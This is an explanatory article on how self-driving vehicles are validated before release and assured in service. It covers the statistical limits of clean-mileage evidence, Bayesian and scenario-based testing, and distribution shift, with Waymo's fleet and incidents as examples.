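# Testing before release and assurance in service for self-driving vehicles

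## What is tested before release and what has to hold afterwards

A self-driving vehicle's hardware and software do all of the driving, with nobody at the wheel or supervising the system. Before the vehicle carries the public, its developer tests it in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. In service, it drives for years through weather and roadworks that the developer does not control, on software that the developer replaces every few weeks. Good test results are some evidence of how the vehicle will perform over those years, but they are weaker evidence than they appear.

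Driverless taxis have made this a practical matter. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In late October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles it now drives carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), but pedestrians are as exposed to an empty taxi as to a full one.

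Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million, according to a Chinese business news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Nearly nine-tenths of the miles through June came from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest came from Austin and Atlanta. Most of the planned growth is in other places.

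### The system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task, with no human supervising while it is active. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of automation from 0 to 5. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination.

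At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and steps in when it makes a mistake. At Level 3, the person need not watch but must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system does all the driving and monitoring and handles its own failures. It must be able to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, without human help, because anyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep.

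A million miles without a crash at Level 2 is the joint record of a system and a driver who kept correcting it, so it does not show how the system would have performed alone.

The manufacturer sets the level of automation according to how it has designed the work to be divided between person and machine. The level doesn't measure how good the system is, so a poor ADS and an excellent one can both be Level 4.

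A Level 4 system is designed to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a set route and only in daytime. A city taxi has a much less restricted domain, but conditions can still change during a trip, as when rain sets in, a crew puts out cones or dirt hides the lane lines. The ADS itself has to determine when such a change calls for a stop, so the ODD can keep the system within its competence only if the system can detect that it is reaching the limits.

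A driverless vehicle can also get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives the vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A person who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. Remote assistance is meant for situations that the ADS cannot manage, so it probably does little about mistakes that the ADS does not detect.

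A release is a version of the driving software that the operator approves and installs across its fleet. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and remedies it. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, so a recalled taxi may not need to go to a garage.

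### The stages of validation

Pre-deployment validation is all the testing and review behind a decision to release an automated driving system (ADS). A working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules many countries apply, is developing a common framework for it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how a developer would follow that framework in practice.

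Testing starts with requirements. Some are precise enough to pass or fail, such as the distances to the vehicle ahead in UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping. Others are general, such as the requirement that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Still others are soft, such as the requirement that the vehicle aim to hold steady in its lane so as not to confuse other road users. For the general requirements, the developer has to argue which collisions are foreseeable and which of those a competent, careful human would have prevented. Op den Camp and de Gelder treat the second question as a research topic. One method for measuring competent driving exists, but only as a proof of concept for keeping one's distance on a highway. A system can also meet every written requirement and still fail in a way the requirements don't cover.

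The next tests use scenarios, which are descriptions of situations the vehicle might meet. Developers draw them from expert knowledge, crash databases and recordings of everyday traffic, then run large numbers of them in simulation, where a crash does no harm. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets out a two-step assessment. Testers first sample scenarios and score the results against fixed rules, and the ADS fails if it breaches any of them. If it breaches none, the testers weigh the likelihood and severity of failures against a tolerable level of risk.

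Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation behind such a risk estimate. For each scenario *s* in the ODD, take how often vehicles meet it, *e*(*s*); the probability that the ADS crashes in it, *p*(*s*); and how bad the crash would be, *c*(*s*). The estimated risk is the total over all scenarios:

*R* = Σ *e*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) × *c*(*s*)

(Strictly, it is an integral, because speeds and distances vary continuously.) Simulation can supply *p* and *c*, but *e* has to come from data on real driving. If a city digs up twice as many streets, *e* doubles for the roadworks scenarios and so does their contribution to the risk, even though the code is unchanged.

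Simulation also cannot cover every scenario, because the number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, and the rare ones are the hardest to collect. Its results depend on models of sensors, vehicles and people, so a simulated pedestrian does only what the model allows.

Closed-track tests use real sensors, brakes and tyres, with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. Engineers use these tests to check whether the simulator's physics is accurate and to stage encounters too dangerous to arrange in traffic. But each run takes time to set up, so there are few runs, and the people who design them know in advance what the vehicle will face.

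Supervised driving on public roads exposes the vehicle to other people behaving freely, which track tests lack. A trained person, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, sits behind the wheel to keep the risk tolerable. But when the specialist takes over, the test no longer shows how the situation would have ended. Engineers can estimate the outcome by replaying the moment in simulation, but the estimate is then subject to the simulator's weaknesses. Serious crashes are also so rare per mile that a test fleet may have none, whether or not its software is good.

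After this stage, Waymo removes the specialist and carries only its own employees, then opens the service to the public. It announced this sequence in July 2026 for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. The public opening can also come in steps, so it is hard to say when testing stops and service begins. In Houston, Waymo took riders from an interest list in February and let anyone hail a car in August, by which time it had carried more than 100,000 riders there.

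The release decision is based on the combined results. Under the UN framework, it includes an audit of the developer's procedures, testing tools and safety management system (the processes and responsibilities by which an organisation finds, assesses and reduces safety risks). The audit can catch a careless developer or an unvalidated simulator, but it adds no observations of the car in traffic. The developer then assembles a safety case and decides whether the system is ready.

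### Who has to be convinced

The next step depends on the country. In the European Union and other places that apply the UN rules, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, a process called type approval. The manufacturer submits its safety case, and the authority reads the test reports, may run its own spot checks, and decides whether the ADS meets the legal requirements.

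In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve them in advance. Those standards developed around equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, and have had little to do with judgement in traffic. Once vehicles are on the road, defect law requires the manufacturer to report any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and remedy it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. States may also require their own permits, as California does for driverless cars.

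Both arrangements have an obvious weakness. Under American defect law, regulators mostly act after problems appear on the road. Type approval requires proof beforehand, but the manufacturer will soon update the system that was approved. This is one reason newer rules such as UN Regulation No. 185 extend the authority's scrutiny beyond approval.

### Passed, safe enough, reliable

"It has been tested and it's safe" sounds like a single statement. It runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

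A system that has passed its tests met the criteria in force at the time, for one release and in the scenarios chosen for testing. This is easy to establish with good records.

Deciding that a system is safe enough to release is a judgement, usually that the residual risk lies below an acceptable level (*Risk Management Core*, 2023). European and UN rules frame this as the absence of "unreasonable risk" and take human driving as the baseline. Under one common criterion, the positive risk balance, the automated vehicle must pose less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. The result depends heavily on which human driving is used for comparison. A taxi that stays on slow streets in dry weather could have a lower risk than the national average for human drivers without driving especially well. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated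 Driving* (2025) notes that the EU's rules tie the acceptance criteria to the system's own operational design domain (ODD), whereas UN Regulation No. 157 does not.

An ADS's reliability in service is the rate at which it fails, per mile or per encounter, under the conditions it actually meets, so it can only be measured in service. Crash rates depend heavily on those conditions. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, for example, are 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, on the kinds of street where its taxis run. An ADS also has a different failure rate for each mix of conditions, and the mix changes when the operator adds a city or the seasons change.

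Waymo separates the last two claims in its publications. It presents its crash data as retrospective and says it judges readiness for the road by the methods in its safety case. The crash data and the safety case can inform each other, for instance through safety performance indicators, which are measured thresholds tied to particular claims in the case.

Both testing and assurance in service also need a definition of failure that goes beyond the obvious case of crashes. A car may fail without hitting anything and without any part being broken. Chen and colleagues point out that the main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, while a separate one, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but perceive or decide badly.

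Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from those roads, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Three cars had entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame. They hit nothing and hurt nobody, so these failures would appear in a count of incursions per construction zone but not in a count of crashes. Before the rides resume, Waymo has to prove that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on highways with a specialist in the car, as it did when it started.

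## What a clean test record can prove

A fairly dangerous driverless car could, by luck, cover a million miles without killing anyone. How much a clean record proves depends on how likely such luck is, and that probability is easy to calculate.

### From zero failures to a limit on the rate

Assume that failures come at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. In *n* miles the car will fail *rn* times on average, and the chance that it does not fail at all is

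P(no failures in *n* miles) = exp(−*rn*)

A car that kills one person per 100 million miles has a 99 per cent chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone. A car ten times as dangerous has a 90 per cent chance, so a million miles without a death is very weak evidence that a car is the safer of the two.

To turn a clean record into a limit, find the rate at which that record would have been a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 2.996, so with 95 per cent confidence

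*r* ≤ 3/*n* (approximately)

The 95 per cent means that any car with a rate above 3/*n* had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. It is not the probability that this car's rate is below the limit, because that also depends on how likely that was before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. A single death during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

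All that mileage would show only that the car is no worse than the average of American driving. Showing that it is better takes far more, because the fleet must have enough deaths for the difference to stand out from chance. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the car's true rate, the miles needed are

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + *z*) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent. The *z* sets the test's power, which is the chance that a car that is safer than people will pass. For a car 20 per cent safer, *z* = 0 gives 5 billion miles, but the car would pass only half the time. Raising the power to 80 per cent (*z* = 0.842) takes 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are impractical to prove. At 80 per cent power, a 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion miles.

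Injuries and crashes are commoner than deaths, so they need fewer miles. These are Kalra and Paddock's results at 95 per cent confidence, with the human rates per 100 million miles in brackets:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
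| Show a 20 per cent improvement, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock regard these figures as optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. But people underreport injuries and crashes, and the death rate changes over time (it was 1.73 in 1994).

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Fleets have since grown much larger. At the pace they assumed, Waymo's 4,000 or so cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months, though 11 billion would still take 13 years. Waymo has actually driven 271.3 million miles, more than any figure in the injury and crash columns. But a company can only run a fleet that size by carrying the public, so it gets this evidence after it has already decided to release the cars.

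### What the aircraft engineers had already worked out

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier in aviation, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to an estimate quoted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

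Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. So after a billion clean hours, the chance of another billion is even. Likewise, 275 million clean miles give only an even chance of another 275 million, which is little assurance for a company planning to drive billions.

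Prior opinion can help, but in the worked examples it has to supply nearly all the confidence. Suppose the requirement is a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. In one example, the observer must already put that chance at 46 per cent for a clean test to raise it to 50 per cent.

A developer's good history could supply the prior. If a method of building systems has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even assuming the new system is like the old ones.

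Debugging doesn't solve the problem either. Developers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and ruling that out requires another long clean run.

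Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They also extrapolated from one experimental program, whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

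Butler and Finelli also question the use of redundancy to justify claims of very high reliability. If each of two systems fails once in a million tries, and they fail independently, both fail together only once in a trillion. Engineers can test the one-in-a-million figures and multiply them, but the result is valid only if the failures are independent, and for software they often aren't. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Separate programmers can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle. A car with a main driving system and a separate safety checker has the same problem, since a strangely shaped load on a trailer may confuse both.

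For cars, matching human drivers is a target about 270 times looser than the aviation one, since the 2013 death rate works out to about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Taxi fleets also run thousands of copies of the same software, which is why driving 275 million miles is now feasible. Some developers aim to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, which brings the target back close to the aviation range.

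### Starting from something better than ignorance

A driverless car is judged on more than its mileage. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to combine the mileage with what the developer knew beforehand.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can honestly supply one. When the test contains no failures, the parts they made up can determine the answer. The conservative version asks for much less. In the main example, the assessor states

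- a confidence *θ* that the car's rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and
- a floor that no car could beat (one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre).

Infinitely many prior distributions fit those two statements. Zhao and colleagues proved which of them leaves the assessor with the least confidence in a claimed limit *p*, and used that one. For a clean record, the worst case puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else at a rate just too high to satisfy the claim. Bayes' rule then gives

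confidence = *θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

and solving for 95 per cent confidence gives

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose *p* is the human death rate and the goal, *ε*, is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is 50 per cent sure needs about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, and one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

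The method can shorten the test by three-quarters, to 69 million miles, but the assessor has most of the confidence before the test begins. The assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and ends up 95 per cent sure that it is no more dangerous than they are.

To justify the 90 per cent, Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety subsystems, such as one that only brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means because they need no machine learning. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as claimed. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a 90 per cent expectation requires eight successes out of eight. For driverless cars, that would mean eight earlier systems, each shown to be a hundred times safer than people over about 27.5 billion clean miles. Waymo's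 whole record is about a hundredth of that distance. An argument from the design could replace some of this history, but it would have to be very strong.

The method also requires more miles after a death than an assessment that starts with every rate equally likely. Suppose one death has occurred and the claim is that the rate is at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor with the same 90 per cent prior needs 3.9 billion miles to support it, against 1.15 billion for one who starts with every rate equally likely. The 90 per cent prior allows for a car that is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the favourable part of the prior.

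A cautious statistical analysis can still overstate safety. Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior is pessimistic for all purposes, because the worst case for one measure of reliability can give overoptimistic answers for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a related problem with vehicle logs. Their example is a safety monitor that either lets the car carry on or intervenes. It can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, the assessor cannot tell which kind of failure occurred. They show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log may lead to a dangerously optimistic claim.

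### What the bound assumes

The 3/*n* rule and similar Bayesian methods are valid only if the failure rate is constant, the system stays the same, the test miles resemble the miles in service, and the miles are independent of one another. A taxi fleet does not fully meet any of these conditions, but we can estimate roughly how much each departure weakens the conclusion.

If the rate varies over time, a clean record limits only the average over the whole test. Suppose the rate rose at the start of the last tenth of the mileage, perhaps because sensors aged. Only *n*/10 clean miles have been driven since then, so the limit on the current rate is 30/*n* rather than 3/*n*. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring a changing rate takes more testing than measuring a constant one, because the tester has to estimate it again at each point in time.

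Differences in road conditions between testing and service cause a similar loss. If heavy rain made up 1 per cent of the test miles and will make up 10 per cent of the miles in service, a clean record is consistent with a car that never fails in the dry but fails in heavy rain at a rate of up to 300/*n*. Its overall rate in service would then be up to 30/*n*. In general, the 3/*n* limit must be multiplied by the largest ratio of a condition's share of service miles to its share of test miles. If the test left out a condition that occurs in service, that ratio is infinite and the record sets no limit on the overall failure rate.

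Under the rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Suppose 4,000 taxis use one version for six weeks before the next release, driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour, which is more than real taxis manage. They cover about 100 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on that version's death rate is still 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

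Zhao and colleagues worked out how many of an old version's clean miles an assessor may count towards a new version. The old version needed 69 million. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of those miles carry over and it needs no further test. At 99 per cent certainty, the new version needs 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met the engineering goal and has only the weaker assurance that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply to an unchanged car in a new city. Even a small doubt about a change can therefore add millions of test miles, which gives developers a good reason to collect evidence on the change itself.

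Test miles are not independent when many cars meet the same trouble. The three Waymo cars on the closed stretch of Highway 101 probably did not provide three separate pieces of evidence about construction zones. A thousand clean passes through one junction likewise provide less evidence than one clean pass through each of a thousand junctions. If the miles come in identical batches of ten, the useful *n* is a tenth of the odometer reading, and the limit on the failure rate is ten times weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some of this dependence by adding another unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another.

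### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to test risky situations directly. If a crash can happen only when somebody runs out from behind a van, a thousand simulated encounters with vans seem more useful than a million miles of empty road.

Scenario testing may be better than ordinary driving at finding faults, but neither approach is better in general. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a simple model with one fault, which the developer fixes perfectly on finding it. Suppose the developer divides driving into 100 types of scenario and tests each equally. If the fault occurs only in a type that makes up one in 10,000 real encounters, that type gets 1 per cent of the tests, a hundred times its natural share, so scenario testing is much more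 likely to catch the fault. But if the type makes up 20 per cent of real encounters, it still gets 1 per cent of the tests, and ordinary driving would find the fault sooner.

The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. Fixing a hundred faults that each appear once in 5,000 years improves safety less than fixing one that appears every five years. Covering every scenario on a list doesn't give a failure rate either, because the list doesn't show how often each scenario occurs. To calculate that rate, the developer needs the sum that Op den Camp and de Gelder use for risk, without the severity term, and must therefore know each scenario type's share of real driving.

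The simulator adds its own error. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated failure rate and a measured one into chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the chance variation but not the bias.

In a made-up example, 500 real encounters produce 17 near misses (3.4 per cent) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but gets only 83 per cent. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91 per cent, and only a better simulator raises it above 95.

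Near misses are common enough for a comparison like that. But 500 real encounters would almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator that also produced none would pass whether or not it was accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evidence about the simulator's physics and development is needed instead. They leave their own treatment of rare failures to later work. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), some other published test methods report failure rates with no statistical evidence that the results reflect the real world.

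### Making rare events common

Importance sampling is a principled way to speed up a test. The tester makes dangerous events happen far more often than they do on the road, then scales the results down by exactly the same factor.

Suppose a sharp cut-in occurs once in 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator stages one in every ten. Ten thousand runs then contain 1,000 cut-ins instead of one. If the car crashes in 20 of those cut-ins, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulator made cut-ins a thousand times too common. The estimate is two crashes per million encounters. Plain random sampling would need about ten million runs to produce a comparable estimate.

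The correction works only if the original frequency is right. If cut-ins really happen three times in 10,000 encounters, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and extra runs won't reveal the mistake. Road tests can go wrong in the same way, because developers sometimes choose routes for their difficulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that results from such routes need a correction before they represent normal driving.

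The tester also has to guess where the danger lies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) ranks each possible manoeuvre by another vehicle according to how often it occurs in traffic and how likely it is to cause a crash. It estimates the crash likelihood using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. This is sensible as long as the car has trouble with the same situations as people do. If the car brakes well for cut-ins but misreads a flag held by a road worker, the simulator will stage many cut-ins and very few flags. In theory the estimate is still unbiased, because the flag failures would appear over enough runs and carry a large weight. But a test of ordinary length may include none of them, and the estimated crash rate would then be too low.

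These methods can find failures in real products. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a trial on a commercial self-driving truck system. In a simulated highway scenario, another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Two learning-based methods found failures where plain random testing found none. Those findings help engineers fix the failures, but they don't give the failure rate on the highway unless the simulated noise matches the noise in the truck's sensors, especially in extreme cases.

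Butler and Finelli's more basic reservation about acceleration was that its benefit depends on how often the system makes decisions in service. If a system makes one decision a month and each decision can be tested in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet the aviation target. A flight controller that makes ten decisions a second would need over a million years of testing. A driving system is much closer to the flight controller. Importance sampling is attractive for cars because most driving decisions are easy, so the tester can skip them. Its weak point is the judgement about which decisions are easy.

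### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so a fleet operator can measure their rate within weeks. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. An engineer might count every encounter in which this time falls below a threshold.

The count does not by itself give a crash rate. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes the usual remedy, extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data. The analyst fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to a time to collision of zero. The review covers a 2025 study in which Anis and colleagues used this method to produce short-term estimates of crash risk, with data from automated vehicles' own sensors on six networks of main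 roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Estimating crash rates from near misses works only if crashes are more severe outcomes of the same process. That seems reasonable for two drivers who misjudge a gap, where a slightly worse misjudgement means a collision. It is less reasonable for a car that fails to see a pedestrian, because such a car may drive for months with comfortable margins, which would not predict the crash, and then hit somebody without braking. A car with quick reactions might also pass closer to others than human drivers do at no extra risk, so its near misses would make it seem more dangerous than it is. Analysts therefore need to check the extrapolation against real crashes of the same kind, and in the same places, as those they want to predict.

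Disengagements, when a person takes over from the system during testing, are an even weaker substitute because their number depends partly on how nervous that person is. Zhao and colleagues (2020) found models of the disengagement trend useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

### Claims that grow with the mileage

Even if no test before release can establish a very low death rate, a company can limit how far it expands service on the evidence it has. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who began with no opinion about the fleet's safety and then saw 10 million clean miles should give it a 91 per cent chance of another clean million, a 50 per cent chance of another 10 million, and only a 9 per cent chance of another 100 million. So the record supports a small extension of the service fairly well but a large one poorly.

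Bishop and colleagues developed a method called confidence bootstrapping, which Salako and Muhammad describe. The operator starts with few vehicles, uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict how long they will run without failure, and expands the fleet as miles without failure strengthen the prediction. The risk is small at first because the fleet is small. However, the method relies on the record from earlier miles applying to later ones, and an expansion usually brings new streets and new software as well as more cars.

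## Why conditions on the road depart from conditions in the test

A mile driven without incident is evidence about later miles only to the extent that they resemble it. For a driverless taxi, that resemblance decreases over time, both because of events outside the operator's control, such as storms, and because of the operator's own decisions, such as opening in a new city.

### Distribution shift

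An ADS relies on machine-learning models to recognise most of what its sensors detect. These models learn from examples and tend to be accurate on similar inputs. When an input is quite different, a model still produces an answer, sometimes with high confidence. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in service and those in its training and test data.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used a detector for traffic cones in construction zones. In its test it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall (the share of real cones it finds) was 95.66 per cent. That figure is an average over the cones in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of them stood in daylight, where the detector finds 97 per cent, and the rest stood in the dark, where it finds 70 per cent.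 Average recall would then be 95.65 per cent. If road crews switched to night work, and 80 per cent of the cones that cars met were in the dark, recall would drop to 75.4 per cent with no change to the software.

Separate figures for day and night would have exposed that weakness, but not a weakness with a type of cone that was missing from the test. Herd and Heinemann faced this problem when they calculated a degree of confidence from their counts. With *r* cones found and *s* missed, their formula sets the uncertainty at 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which here is 0.0008, or practically none. That figure accounts only for the size of the sample, so they added more uncertainty by hand in case the data were poor. How much to add is a matter of judgement, and that judgement matters most when conditions change.

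Weather can change conditions on a familiar street within hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city during a storm in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo had been allowed to charge for driverless rides there since August 2023, so it had more experience in San Francisco than in most places. But driving on a dry street does little to prepare a car for standing water, which covers the lane markings and whose depth is hard to judge.

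### New places and new vehicles

An operator also changes the inputs deliberately when it expands the ODD. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, describes Waymo's expansion there in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In December 2022 the ODD was San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of Northern and Southern California in November 2025. The November 2025 approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

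An expansion changes how often each scenario in the first section's risk sum occurs, and it adds scenarios for which nobody has measured the chance of a crash. San Diego's transit agency raised one such scenario when it objected that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks. The Commission's staff answered that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. They approved the expansion in August 2026, after asking Waymo for its procedures for operational disruptions.

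How much experience carries over to a new area is disputed. In a filing to the Commission, Waymo (2026) argued that an established operator should not have to attest to on-road experience again each time its ODD changes, because its vehicles already have that experience. The argument is reasonable for stopping for pedestrians, which is much the same task everywhere, but it is weaker for trolley crossings and weaker still for a new model of vehicle. Freeways were also an expansion, and California has since withdrawn permission for them because of the incursions into construction zones.

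California's minimum test mileage can screen out a bad system, but it is too low to show that a system is good. The state's new rules require 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for a light vehicle, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a failure put an upper limit of 60 per million miles on the failure rate. That limit is about nine times Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes by human drivers in San Francisco.

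### The long tail

Even in one city with no storms, a car will keep meeting situations its developer has never seen. These situations, called the long tail, are each very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common.

If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurred once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one every 1,000 miles on average. A test of a million miles would produce about 1,000 encounters, covering some 950 kinds. Even if the developer perfectly fixed the car's response to all of these, about 90 per cent of the kinds would remain unseen, and the car would still meet one of the unseen kinds every 1,100 miles on average.

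A developer can estimate the size of the unseen part with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. The chance that the next odd situation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. In this example, about 905 kinds would have appeared once in 1,000 encounters, which gives a 90 per cent chance that the next encounter is of a new kind. The estimate depends on how the encounters are sorted into kinds. An engineer who files every strange object under "debris" will count few new kinds and be wrongly reassured.

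A large share of the rare situations on the road are combinations of conditions. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. On 4 July 2026, holiday crowds brought traffic in San Francisco to a standstill. Waymo cars idled in the jam until their batteries ran flat and then blocked the road for hours, while others caught fire amid the fireworks (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The cars could have passed separate tests for heavy traffic and low battery and still have been stranded when the two occurred together.

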